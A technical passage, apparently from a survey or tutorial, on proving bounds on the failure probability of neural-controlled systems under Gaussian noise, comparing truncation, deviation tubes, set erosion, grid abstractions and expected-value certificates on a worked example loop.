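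Sampling error is a further limit. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each polytope's probability from 100,000 random samples and calculate a statistical confidence for the final answer. This confidence exceeds 99.99% in almost all of their tests, but their formula gives a much lower value for rare failures. Even if every sample is safe, they can certify a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ with at most 78% confidence. They would need at least 600,000 samples to reach 99.99%. The formula also requires the true branch probabilities, but they use estimates instead.

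In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples near the safety boundary to decide where to cut the input space. They fit regression trees to these samples to identify regions that are likely to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then use those regions to compute a guaranteed range for the probability of safety.

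### Keeping the number of noise variables small

All these methods become harder to use as the horizon grows, because every step adds noise variables. A drone with six noise coordinates per step has 300 noise variables after 50 steps. More variables mean more boxes or harder integrals, and each pass through the controller can split the sets again.

In a stable loop, old noise has little effect on the current state, so the analyst can replace it with an interval. In the example loop, the state is a weighted sum of the last ten noise values plus x_{t−10}/1,024. At κ = 5, x_{t−10} is at most 1 in magnitude, so its term is at most 0.001. The verifier can therefore keep ten noise variables and lower the safe limit from 0.6 to 0.599. This raises the inner part of the bound for each step of the horizon by about 5%, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, however long the loop runs.

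The saving depends on how quickly the controller damps disturbances. If the loop retained 95% of the state at each step instead of half, noise from ten steps ago would still have 60% of its original effect. The effect would take about 135 steps to fall to a thousandth of its original size, which is longer than the horizon, so the analyst would have to keep every variable.

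## Bounding the deviation from the noise-free trajectory

The analyst can bound how far the combined noise pushes the state from the noise-free trajectory, instead of tracking every noise value. This distance has its own probability distribution, and a probabilistic bound on it does not require truncating the Gaussian.

### Separating the noise from the dynamics

Suppose the loop runs twice from the same initial state, once with noise and once without. If g(x) = f(x, π(x)) stands for one noise-free step of the whole loop, the two trajectories follow

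x_{t+1} = g(x_t) + w_t and y_{t+1} = g(y_t), with y_0 = x_0.

The stochastic deviation is the distance ‖x_t − y_t‖ between the noisy state x_t and the noise-free state y_t. Suppose the analyst proves that, from every allowed initial state, the deviation at step t is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. A set-based verifier computes the reachable set of the noise-free loop at step t, and the analyst enlarges it by r in every direction. The enlarged set contains x_t with probability at least 1 − δ.

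Liu and colleagues call this the separation strategy in their 2024 paper on probabilistic reachability. It works with any sound verifier, because the set computation involves no random noise. The set computation can still include bounded disturbances with unknown statistics, as long as the noisy and noise-free trajectories are subject to the same disturbances.

Their formulation also gives both trajectories the same control inputs. This suits commands fixed in advance, but a neural controller reacts to the noisy state, so the two trajectories get different commands. The analyst therefore has to include the network in g, as above, and the combined dynamics of the network and the physics must satisfy every property the theorem requires.

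### The deviation theorem

The theorem covers sub-Gaussian noise. A random vector w with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

E[e^{λ⟨ℓ,w⟩}] ≤ e^{λ²σ²/2} for every number λ and every unit vector ℓ,

where ⟨ℓ,w⟩ is the component of w in the direction ℓ. When λ is large, the largest noise values dominate the average on the left, so the inequality limits the tails in every direction. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate satisfies it with equality. Any zero-mean noise confined to the interval from −b to b satisfies it with σ = b. Student's t-distribution does not satisfy it for any σ, because its tails make the average infinite.

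The dynamics need a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that one step never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of L:

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

If L is below 1, the loop is contractive and old disturbances fade. Liu and colleagues prove that for independent sub-Gaussian noise the deviation at step t is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

r = √( σ²(L^{2t} − 1)/(L² − 1) · (ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)) ),

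where n is the number of state coordinates, log is the natural logarithm, and

ε₁ = 2 log(1 + 2/ε)/(1 − ε)² and ε₂ = 2/(1 − ε)².

The analyst can choose any ε between 0 and 1. A small ε brings ε₂ close to 2 but increases ε₁, so the best choice depends on n and δ.

The fraction (L^{2t} − 1)/(L² − 1) is the sum 1 + L² + L⁴ + … with t terms, which equals t when L = 1. Each noise value contributes σ² to the variance when it arrives, and each later step multiplies that contribution by at most L². The second factor sets how many standard deviations to allow, and it grows slowly as δ shrinks. A bound that uses only the variance, through Markov's inequality, grows in proportion to √(1/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁶, √(1/δ) is 1,000, while √log(1/δ) is 3.7.

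### The averaged moment generating function

The left side of the sub-Gaussian inequality is the moment generating function of the noise. In a linear loop, the deviation is a weighted sum of noise values, so it is also sub-Gaussian. This argument fails in a nonlinear loop, because the noise-free trajectory is no longer the mean of the noisy ones. For example, ReLU(0) is 0, but the mean of ReLU(w) for zero-mean Gaussian w is about 0.4σ. The deviation then has a nonzero mean, which the definition of sub-Gaussian noise does not allow.

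Liu and colleagues get around this by averaging over directions, using a function that Altschuler and Talwar introduced in work on sampling algorithms. The proof runs as follows, first for L = 1:

1. For a deviation v, let Φ_λ(v) be the average of e^{λ⟨ℓ,v⟩} over all unit vectors ℓ. It depends only on the length of v and increases with it. In one dimension the only directions are +1 and −1, so Φ_λ(v) is (e^{λv} + e^{−λv})/2, the hyperbolic cosine of λv. The expected value of Φ_λ is the averaged moment generating function.
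2. The next deviation is g(x_t) − g(y_t) + w_t. Because L = 1, the difference g(x_t) − g(y_t) is no longer than the current deviation v_t, so its Φ_λ is no larger. Its direction may have changed, but Φ_λ ignores direction.
3. Adding independent sub-Gaussian noise multiplies the expected value of Φ_λ by at most e^{λ²σ²/2}.
4. The deviation starts at zero, where Φ_λ = 1. (The paper prints 0 here, but the average of e⁰ is 1.) After t steps the expected value is therefore at most e^{λ²σ²t/2}.
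5. A deviation longer than r would make Φ_λ larger than its value at length r, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most e^{λ²σ²t/2} divided by that value. Choosing the best λ gives the bound.

For any other L, dividing both states at step t by L^t produces a loop with Lipschitz constant 1 and noise whose size changes over time. Undoing the division at the end gives the sum of powers of L² in the theorem.

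In one dimension the last step simplifies, because the hyperbolic cosine of λr is at least e^{λr}/2. If s² = σ²(L^{2t} − 1)/(L² − 1), the probability that the deviation exceeds r is at most

2e^{−r²/(2s²)}.

This corresponds to ε₁ = 2 log 2 and ε₂ = 2, the values Liu and colleagues recommend for one-dimensional systems in their 2024 paper on safety verification.

In more dimensions the original constants are loose. For six independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.001, the exact radius is 4.74, but the formula gives 7.88 even with the best ε. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues uses improved constants,

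ε₁ = log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε²,

which reduce the radius to 5.42. When Liu and colleagues call their bound tight, they mean that no better dependence on n and δ is possible under the same assumptions. They acknowledge that the constants can be improved.

In the original formula, ε should be small, whereas the improved formula usually needs an ε close to 1. The 2025 paper gives the improved constants but lists ε = 1/16 for its experiments. In one dimension with δ = 0.001, this would make the radius 14 times as large as it would be with ε = 15/16. Liu, Ma and Chen use 15/16 in a later paper, so 1/16 is probably left over from the original formula.

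### Why truncation gives a wider tube

Liu and colleagues set their theorem beside the bound that truncation would give. They cut each of the t noise values at a radius that it exceeds with probability at most δ/t, and then add up the largest allowed effects:

‖x_t − y_t‖ ≤ (L^t − 1)/(L − 1) · √( σ²(ε₁n + ε₂ log(t/δ)) ).

The extra t inside the logarithm comes from the union bound and has little effect. The first factor matters more. It is the sum 1 + L + L² + … in the truncation bound, but the square root of 1 + L² + L⁴ + … in the theorem. At L = 1, the truncation bound grows in proportion to t, while the theorem's bound grows in proportion to √t.

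The bound is loose because the truncation set allows every noise value to be as large as possible and to push in the same direction. In a random walk x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t with κ = 3, the reachable set extends to 150σ after 50 steps. Independent noise values mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the state is only √50 σ, or about 7.1σ, and the edge of the set is about 21 standard deviations away. No choice of κ removes this effect, since truncation limits the size of each value but not how the values combine.

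For a linear scalar loop x_{t+1} = ax_t + w_t, with a between 0 and 1, the difference has a simple formula. Noise cut at κσ can eventually push the state as far as

κσ(1 + a + a² + …) = κσ/(1 − a).

The variance of the state settles at σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − a²), so a tube of κ standard deviations of the state has a half-width of κσ/√(1 − a²). Dividing the first half-width by the second gives

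√(1 − a²)/(1 − a) = √((1 + a)/(1 − a)).

This ratio is 1.7 at a = 0.5, 4.4 at a = 0.9 and 14 at a = 0.99. Truncation overstates the width more when the effect of old noise decays more slowly in the loop.

In the example loop, even the smallest of these ratios raises the limit from 3 standard deviations to 5.2, which a Gaussian value is about 13,000 times less likely to exceed.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference on a two-dimensional linear system with a factor of −0.93. With δ = 0.001, all 5,000 simulated trajectories stayed within the theorem's bound for 15 steps. The two formulas give a truncation bound about four times as wide as the theorem's at step 15. The theorem's bound is about 1.5 times the exact radius for this system because its constants are loose.

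### From one step to the whole trajectory

The theorem bounds the deviation at a single step. In their 2024 safety-verification paper, Liu and colleagues extend it to the whole trajectory with the union bound, allowing each of the N steps a risk of δ/N. This changes the formula only by replacing log(1/δ) with log(N/δ). In one dimension with δ = 0.01, the bound rises from 3.26 standard deviations for one step to only 5.26 for 5,000 steps.

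The same paper also describes an alternative test, which Liu and colleagues call set erosion. It shrinks the safe set by r on every side, instead of enlarging the reachable set by r, and checks that the noise-free loop stays inside what is left. The two tests are equivalent for reachable sets, but erosion also works with methods that don't compute reachable sets, such as barrier functions.

In the example loop, the noise-free trajectory stays at 0, so the check passes whenever r is at most 0.6. Setting r = 0.6 and solving for δ gives the smallest failure probability that each version can prove over 50 steps:

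| Bound on the deviation | Proven failure probability |
|---|---|
| General formula, original constants | 0.010 |
| General formula, improved constants | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Direct bound for one dimension | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first two rows each use their best value of ε. All three results improve on the 0.135 from plain truncation. The last is 14 times the bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ from exact Gaussian probabilities, but it applies more generally, to any scalar loop, linear or not, that has Lipschitz constant 0.5 and a noise-free trajectory that stays at 0, and to any independent sub-Gaussian noise with the same σ.

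The bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, however, requires the noise to be independent over time. If a gust kept the same value w for the whole run, the state of the example loop would approach 2w, and the loop would fail whenever |w| exceeded 0.3. The probability of this is 0.0027, about 20 times that bound. The truncation bound of 0.135 still holds for such noise.

The advantage of set erosion is largest for loops that contract slowly. Liu and colleagues test it on x_{t+1} = 0.99x_t + w_t, where the noise has variance 0.001. For a safe limit of 1 and a horizon of 100 steps, their formula bounds the failure probability by 0.002. Plain truncation can verify safety only up to κ = 0.5, where the noise has a 62% chance of falling outside the truncation set at each step, so it gives no useful bound on the failure probability. In their plots, the set-erosion bound is close to estimates from three million simulated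 trajectories and much tighter than the bound from an earlier method based on martingales.

Their other test is a three-state unicycle that must reach a target while avoiding three obstacles. They set δ = 10⁻⁴, shrank the safe region, and used the tool FOSSIL to find a barrier certificate for the noise-free system. None of 20,000 simulated noisy trajectories hit an obstacle. This is a weak check of such a small δ, because a system with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ would produce no failures in about one in seven such experiments.

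### Probabilistic tubes

The union bound adds a separate failure probability for every step, ignoring that neighbouring states are closely related. It also fails in continuous time, where the sum would run over infinitely many moments. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues avoids both problems with a probabilistic tube, which sets a radius for each moment so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation stays within the radius at every moment.

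The proof uses the same function Φ_λ. For L = 1, its expected value grows by at most a factor of e^{λ²σ²/2} per step. Multiplying Φ_λ at step t by e^{λ²σ²(N−t)/2} cancels this growth and gives a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Doob's inequality then bounds the deviation over the whole run at once, because the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever exceeds a threshold is at most its starting value divided by that threshold.

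For a one-dimensional loop with L = 1, N = 50 and δ = 0.01, the resulting tube has a constant half-width of 23σ. The tube from the union bound is narrower for the first 28 steps, but its half-width grows to 30σ by the end.

For contractive loops, the supermartingale argument alone gives very wide tubes at early steps. The discrete-time formula as printed also gives a value that is too small by a factor of L when L is below 1, so it should not be used there. Liu and colleagues provide a separate theorem for contractive loops that divides the horizon into blocks, applies the union bound across blocks, and uses the supermartingale argument within each one. In their test, the best block length was 19 steps for L = 0.9999 but a single step for L = 0.99, which reduces the method to the union bound. A loop that contracts as quickly as the example loop therefore benefits only from the better constants,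 not from the supermartingale argument.

Liu and colleagues apply the continuous-time version to a unicycle and verify that it avoids its obstacles with probability 99.9% over horizons of 2 and 5 time units. They also control a chain of three masses connected by springs and dampers, using a controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem subject to the shrunken safe limits. With a margin based on Markov's inequality, the problem had no solution for any δ below 0.04. With the new margin, the controller worked at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated trajectories stayed within the limits. Because this experiment used blocks of one step, it shows the benefit of the √log(1/δ) dependence but not of the supermartingale argument.

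In *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion*, Liu, Ma and Chen (2025) use the tube to plan control inputs. They optimise a noise-free trajectory inside the shrunken safe set and then apply the same inputs to the noisy system, which stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The inputs are fixed in advance, so they don't correct deviations. If the system's dynamics drive nearby trajectories apart, the tube widens exponentially. A neural controller can counteract this, but the analyst then has to prove how strongly it does so.

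### Certifying the Lipschitz constant of a neural loop

For neural loops, the weak point of this approach is proving a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. The certified bound may be far above the true constant, and because the width of the tube depends on powers of L, the tube may be much wider than necessary.

A simple way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The example network has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (1, −1), each with norm √2, so its bound is 2. The plant adds half the command to the state, so the bound for the whole loop is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while the true constant is 0.5. With L = 2, δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 50 steps, the tube leaves the safe set at the second step.

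Better analysis of the network alone does not solve the problem. Its exact Lipschitz constant is 1, but combining this with the plant gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because the calculation ignores that the command opposes the state. The analyst has to bound the slope of the whole loop:

| Method | Certified L | Proven failure probability over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2 | none |
| Exact constant of the network, plant added separately | 1.5 | none |
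| Slope of the whole loop, neurons treated as unrelated | 1 | none |
| Slope of the whole loop, states split at zero | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the third row, each neuron's slope can have any magnitude from 0 to 1, so the loop's slope lies between 0 and 1. Splitting the states at zero gives the exact slope of 0.5, just as it made bound propagation exact.

An imperfect certificate can still be useful. With L = 0.75, the one-dimensional bound puts the failure probability at no more than 0.038, whereas plain truncation with a growth factor of 0.75 gave a union bound of 6.7. The tube gives a tighter bound than the 0.135 from exact truncation when the certified L is below about 0.80, and it gives no guarantee once L reaches about 0.86.

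The theorem assumes that the Lipschitz constant L holds for every pair of states, but a safety proof only needs it to hold within the safe set. By Kirszbraun's theorem, g can be extended from the safe set to all states with the same Lipschitz constant. The bound applies to the loop that uses this extension, which behaves identically to the original loop until the state leaves the safe set. The analyst can therefore ignore how steep the network is outside the safe set.

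The choice of units also affects L. Consider a linear loop in which the first coordinate becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and the second becomes 0.5x₂. Disturbances eventually halve at every step, but the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is 2.1 in the original units, because x₂ has a large effect on x₁. Measuring x₂ in units a tenth as large lowers the constant to 0.61, but noise in x₂ then counts ten times as much in the distance.

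Liu and colleagues use a weighted distance of this kind for a four-state model of a fixed-wing aircraft following a straight line. With δ = 10⁻⁴, all 2,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the computed sets for 200 steps. However, they estimated the Lipschitz constants with a simulation-based method, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. The aircraft's controller was a conventional feedback law, and none of the experiments in these papers uses a neural network controller.

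### Sensor noise and uncertain gains

The theorem covers process noise, which is random noise added to the state. It does not cover sensor noise, which passes through the network first. An analyst can truncate the sensor noise and treat it as a bounded disturbance in the noise-free set computation, without truncating the process noise. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the failure probability is at most δ plus the total tail mass of the sensor noise.

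In the example loop, the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.02. Truncating it at 4.3 standard deviations extends the noise-free set to ±0.086, which leaves 0.514 for the process noise, and the bound over 50 steps is about 0.006. Truncating both kinds of noise gave 0.64, even with exact propagation.

Uncertain gains are another case, because their effect grows with the state. Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, study linear systems of the form

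x_{t+1} = A(ξ_t)x_t + w_t,

where the random vector ξ_t changes the matrix A at every step. They assume that ξ_t is bounded, but w_t can be any sub-Gaussian noise, including an untruncated Gaussian. They derive two kinds of bound.

The sub-Gaussian bound updates the variance proxy with a matrix that covers the worst value of ξ_t at every step. If the actuator gain in the example loop varied by up to 20%, the factor 0.5 would vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and the bound would use 0.6 throughout. The proven failure probability over 50 steps would rise from 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.001.

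The sub-exponential bound averages over ξ_t instead, which usually gives a smaller variance proxy. This is possible because the bound requires the moment generating function inequality only for small λ, but it therefore controls the far tail less tightly. For small δ, its margin grows in proportion to log(1/δ), compared with √log(1/δ) for the sub-Gaussian bound.

In a three-state example, Moussa and colleagues find that the two margins are equal near δ = 0.0045 after nine steps. The sub-Gaussian margin is smaller than the sub-exponential one only when δ is below that value. It also depends on which variance proxy is used. When the proxy's trace was minimised at each step, the margin increased substantially over 60 steps. A simpler proxy with equal variance in all directions grew much more slowly and is guaranteed to converge.

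Both bounds apply to a single step. Splitting a total risk of 0.01 evenly over 50 steps leaves 0.0002 per step, in the range where the sub-Gaussian bound was better in the example. Neither bound applies directly to a nonlinear neural loop. Even in a linear loop, a Gaussian gain error would first have to be truncated and its tail mass added to the failure probability.

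## Integrating the full Gaussian: finite abstractions and expected-value certificates

The deviation bound keeps the whole Gaussian, but it depends on one Lipschitz constant for the entire loop. An analyst can also keep the tails by integrating the noise density directly, either over grid cells or to compute the expected value of a function of the state.

### A grid with an unsafe sink

A finite abstraction replaces the loop with a Markov chain, which moves at random between finitely many states. The analyst divides the safe set into a grid of cells and makes each cell a state. One more state, the sink, represents everything outside the grid. It counts as unsafe, and once the chain enters it, the chain never leaves.

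In the example loop, 12 cells of width 0.1 cover the safe set. Take the cell from 0.1 to 0.2. Neither neuron switches inside it, so bound propagation is exact there, and the next state before noise lies between 0.05 and 0.1. The Gaussian around that point gives the probability of landing in each cell. Since the point varies with the starting state, each probability has a smallest and a largest value:

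| Next state | Smallest probability | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to −0.2 | 0.0013 | 0.0060 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.341 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sink | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

A noise value in the tail now contributes only the failure risk of the state it leads to. For example, a value of −3.1σ moves the state from 0.15 to −0.235, which lies in a safe cell with a small chance of failing later.

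The analyst then computes, for each cell, an upper bound on the probability of failing within k steps. For k = 0, the bound is 0 for every cell and 1 for the sink. For each further step, the bound is an average of the previous bounds at all possible destinations, weighted by the worst-case probabilities that the intervals allow. To find these weights, the analyst starts with every destination at its minimum probability, then raises the most dangerous destination as far as its interval allows, then the next most dangerous, and so on until the total reaches 1.

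After 50 steps, the bound for the starting cell is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is nine times the true failure probability and about 1,500 times lower than the 0.135 from plain truncation. It also doesn't require choosing κ. The bound is still loose mainly because the calculation treats every state in a cell almost as if it were at the cell's outer edge, so using smaller cells tightens it.

### Linear systems with ReLU controllers

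*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds such a grid for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise. For each pair of cells, the method searches for an upper bound q on the probability of jumping from the first to the second. A solver checks whether any state in the first cell could reach the second with probability q or more. If none could, q is a valid bound, and a binary search lowers it. The solver represents each ReLU exactly, as either on or off, so this step adds no error from linear bounds on the network.

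The test for "probability q or more" is less precise. It computes the probability of landing on the correct side of each face of the target cell and takes the smallest. For the jump from the cell [0.1, 0.2] into the cell [0, 0.1], this gives 0.69 instead of 0.38. The loss is negligible for distant cells. For example, the bound for the cell [0.5, 0.6] is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Upper bounds on the probabilities of all the jumps out of a cell add up to more than 1. In the example loop, even the exact upper bounds total 1.19, so a recursion that added them would inflate the total probability by 19% at each step and by a factor of more than 6,000 over 50 steps. Sun and colleagues therefore count the most dangerous destinations first and stop when the total reaches 1. They also merge pairs of target cells that lie far apart. No single state has a high jump probability for both cells,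 so they can bound the merged pair by the larger of the two bounds plus a small margin, instead of their sum.

Their test case is a robot that moves in a plane and steers using a laser scanner. Its controller has three hidden layers and 32 neurons in total. For horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps, their bounds were tighter than those of an earlier interval method on the same coarse grid. For one cell, they compared the bounds with about 10,000 simulated trajectories. The bounds stayed above the simulated probability, but the gap widened as the horizon grew.

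Sun and colleagues compute the probability that the robot is in an unsafe place at step k, not at any step up to k. Making the unsafe cells absorbing, so that the chain never leaves them, corrects this. The grid also covers only the workspace, and they describe no state for positions outside it. Gaussian noise can carry the robot past any boundary, so an analyst who uses the method should add a sink state for those positions. Otherwise, the recursion can miss the risk of leaving the workspace.

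### Neural networks as the dynamics

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, include the sink explicitly. In their systems, the next state is a neural network's output plus Gaussian noise. The network can represent the physics and a neural controller together. Several such networks can be available at each step, and the method looks for the choices that give the highest guaranteed probability of completing a task. With only one network, the problem is ordinary verification.

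The construction works as follows:

1. Whiten the noise and lay a grid of boxes in the whitened coordinates. The probability of landing in a box is then a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities.
2. For each cell, compute linear bounds on the network and evaluate them at the cell's corners. This gives a region that contains every possible next state before noise.
3. Enclose that region in a box. The point of the box nearest the centre of a target cell gives the largest probability of landing there, and the farthest corner gives the smallest.
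4. Assign everything outside the safe region to an absorbing state.

In the example loop, the third step reproduces the intervals in the table. For the target from 0 to 0.1, the nearest point is 0.05 and the farthest is 0.1. The enclosing box can loosen the bounds in higher dimensions, but it avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for every pair of cells. For target cells that overlap the box, Adams and colleagues use the tighter region from the second step to compute the lower bound.

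The printed formula for the outside state subtracts the probability of landing outside from 1. It should presumably subtract the probability of landing inside the safe region, since the printed version would give the outside state nearly all the probability when the true risk is small.

To limit the number of cells, the method starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. Adams and colleagues ran three experiments on a laptop processor:

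| State variables | Layers × neurons | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 | 4 × 50 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

The three-variable system is a car that has to overtake an obstacle. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest cells would have needed about five times as many cells. In the five-variable system, Adams and colleagues found large regions from which the task almost always succeeds, and others from which it almost never does.

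The noise listed for the five-variable system does not fit that result. The stated variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22, and three of the variables must stay within ±0.4. Even if the network put all three at zero, the noise would take at least one of them out of range with probability 20% in a single step. The listed value may instead be a standard deviation, which would put the limit eight standard deviations from zero.

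These results suggest that the number of state variables limits the method more than the size of the network. With 12 cells per variable, a six-variable system has about three million cells and nine trillion possible jumps between them. Selective splitting delays this growth, but a drone with 12 state variables is far beyond the systems tested.

### Truncating the state space

A grid can cover only a bounded region, so the abstraction truncates the state instead of the noise. This truncation adds no error if the safe set is bounded, because leaving the grid is the failure the analyst wants to count.

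The drawback appears when the safe set is unbounded. Suppose only states above 0.6 were unsafe in the example loop. A grid from −0.6 to 0.6 would still send every state below −0.6 to the sink, which would double the exact failure probability. Adding two cells would extend the grid to −0.8, and the probability that the loop goes below −0.8 within 50 steps is only about 10⁻¹⁰.

Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, derive an error bound for this kind of cut. Their aim is to approximate the probability density of the state at each step. They ignore jumps whose density is at most ε and build a bounded region that contains every state reachable through the remaining jumps. Their theorem says that the density computed on this region differs from the true density at step t by at most ε_t at any point, where

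ε_{t+1} = ε + M·ε_t.

M is the integral of the transition density over all current states, maximized over the next state. For the loop x_{t+1} = ax_t + w_t with the noise cut at ασ, ε is φ(α)/σ and M is 1/a, where φ is the standard normal density.

In the example loop M is 2, so the error bound doubles at every step and reaches about 10¹⁵ · ε after 50 steps:

| Noise cut | Bound on the density error | N · p |
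|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.135 |
| 5σ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10σ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²² |

For comparison, the true density of the state never exceeds 4, so the theorem gives no useful information at 5σ. Truncating at 10σ is enough, because Gaussian tails shrink faster than the error bound grows.

The N · p column bounds the total probability of all runs that the cut removes, whatever the dynamics, while the density error column concerns the largest error at any single point. A contracting loop concentrates any missing probability into a smaller space, which raises the density error there. In an expanding loop, M is below 1 and the error bound levels off. In Soudjani and Abate's example with σ = 0.1 and five steps, the bound is 35.9φ(α) for a = 1.2 and 82.1φ(α) for a = 0.8, even though the second case needs a smaller region. An analyst who needs only a failure probability should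 therefore use N · p for the cut.

Soudjani and Abate note that there is no truncation error when the question is whether the state stays in a bounded safe set, so only the error from the size of the cells remains. They give one formula for this error when working forwards from the initial state and another when working backwards from the horizon. For the example loop, the forward formula contains the same factor of 10¹⁵. The backward formula gives an error of about 726 times the cell width. Reducing this to 10⁻⁵ would take 87 million cells, whereas interval probabilities gave a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁵ with 12 cells. The backward formula applies the steepest slope of the noise density to every cell, even those from which failure is almost impossible. Soudjani and Abate point out that local slopes would give smaller errors.

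Their experiment suggests that these formulas are conservative. For a safe set from 0 to 1, ten steps and cells 0.00007 wide, the guaranteed error bounds ranged from 0.008 to 0.056, but the forward and backward estimates of the probability differed by only about 10⁻⁶.

### A certificate based on expected values

A certificate replaces the grid with a single function V of the state. V is never negative and is large on the unsafe set. If g(x) is the next state before noise, the analyst has to find constants c ≥ 0 and v > 0 such that

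- E[V(g(x) + w)] ≤ V(x) + c for every safe state x, and
- V(x) ≥ v for every unsafe state x.

The failure probability over N steps is then at most

P(F) ≤ (V(x_0) + cN)/v.

To prove this, we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of V rises by at most c per step while a run is safe and does not change once the run is frozen, so after N steps it is at most V(x_0) + cN. Every failed run is frozen at a state where V is at least v, and V is at least zero for the other runs, so the expected value is also at least v · P(F). Dividing by v gives the bound.

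For the example loop, take V(x) = cosh(λx) with λ = 30. The Gaussian expectation has an exact formula:

E[cosh(30(0.5x + w))] = e^{λ²σ²/2} cosh(15x) = 90.0 cosh(15x).

With y = cosh(15x), V(x) equals 2y² − 1, so the expected rise in one step is 90.0y − 2y² + 1. This is largest at y = 22.5, where x is about ±0.25, and gives c ≈ 1,014. On the unsafe set V is at least cosh(18), or about 3.28 × 10⁷. The bound is

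P(F) ≤ (1 + 50 × 1,014)/(3.28 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻³.

This bound is about 90 times lower than the one from plain truncation, again without truncating the noise. It is about ten times higher than the deviation bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, partly because c has to cover the worst safe state. The calculation therefore adds 1,014 at every step, which is how much the expected value of V rises at x = 0.25. At x = 0, near which the loop spends most of its time, the expected value rises by only 89.

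A function that changes with the number of steps left can avoid this waste. The failure bounds from the 12-cell grid form a certificate of this kind. They equal 1 on the unsafe set, and their expected value never rises from one step to the next, so c is zero.

### Tails in a computed expectation

The expectation of the cosh function can be computed exactly, which is unusual. If V is a neural network, a verifier typically has to bound the expectation numerically. It can split the noise into cells, multiply the probability of each cell by the largest value of V that noise in the cell can produce, and add the results. The two outermost cells extend to infinity, so if V has no upper limit, its largest value there can be infinite. Leaving those cells out avoids an infinite bound but omits their contribution to the expectation.

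Leaving out the tails makes the bound unsound, and even tails with little probability can cause a large error. Noise beyond ±3σ has a probability of 0.27%, but it accounts for half of the expected value of cosh(30w) because V grows so quickly. Without it, c falls from 1,014 to 254 and the claimed bound falls to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴.

That number happens to be above the true failure probability, but other choices of λ give numbers below it. With λ = 100, the correct calculation gives a useless bound above 1. The same calculation without the tails gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, about half the true failure probability, and with λ = 200 it gives 8 × 10⁻⁷. As λ grows, the claimed bound tends to zero, because noise within ±3σ cannot make this loop fail. An optimiser searching for the best certificate would therefore move towards these false results.

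The remedy is to bound how fast V grows. A ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L_V, so noise of size |w| can raise V by at most L_V|w|. For one Gaussian noise value, the part of the expectation beyond ±κσ is then at most

p(κ) · V(g(x)) + 2σφ(κ) · L_V.

The verifier adds this term to the sum over the bounded cells. For a function that grows exponentially, such as cosh, the bounded cells must extend further out. The noise beyond ±6σ has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ but contributes 0.13% of the expected value.

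The analyst can also cap V at v. The certificate remains valid because the proof doesn't need larger values. The tail then contributes at most v · p(κ) to the expectation, which raises c by the same amount and the final bound by N · p(κ). Plain truncation adds the same term, but κ can now be large without causing the check to fail. At 6σ, the added term is 10⁻⁷ for the example loop.

### Noise assumptions in neural certificates

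Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, train neural networks as certificates for systems with neural controllers. They build on a general approach in which one program trains the network on sampled states and a verifier then checks the certificate's conditions over the whole state space. If a condition fails, the counterexamples go into the training data.

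Their method requires noise that is either bounded or has independent coordinates, so a Gaussian with independent coordinates qualifies. They also assume that the state space is closed and bounded. This is reasonable for the noise they study, which disturbs the controller's measurements, because limits on the command can keep the state bounded however large the measurement error is. The assumption does not hold for Gaussian noise added directly to the state, but the analyst can then restrict the analysis to a bounded region and count leaving it as a failure, as a grid abstraction does with its sink state.

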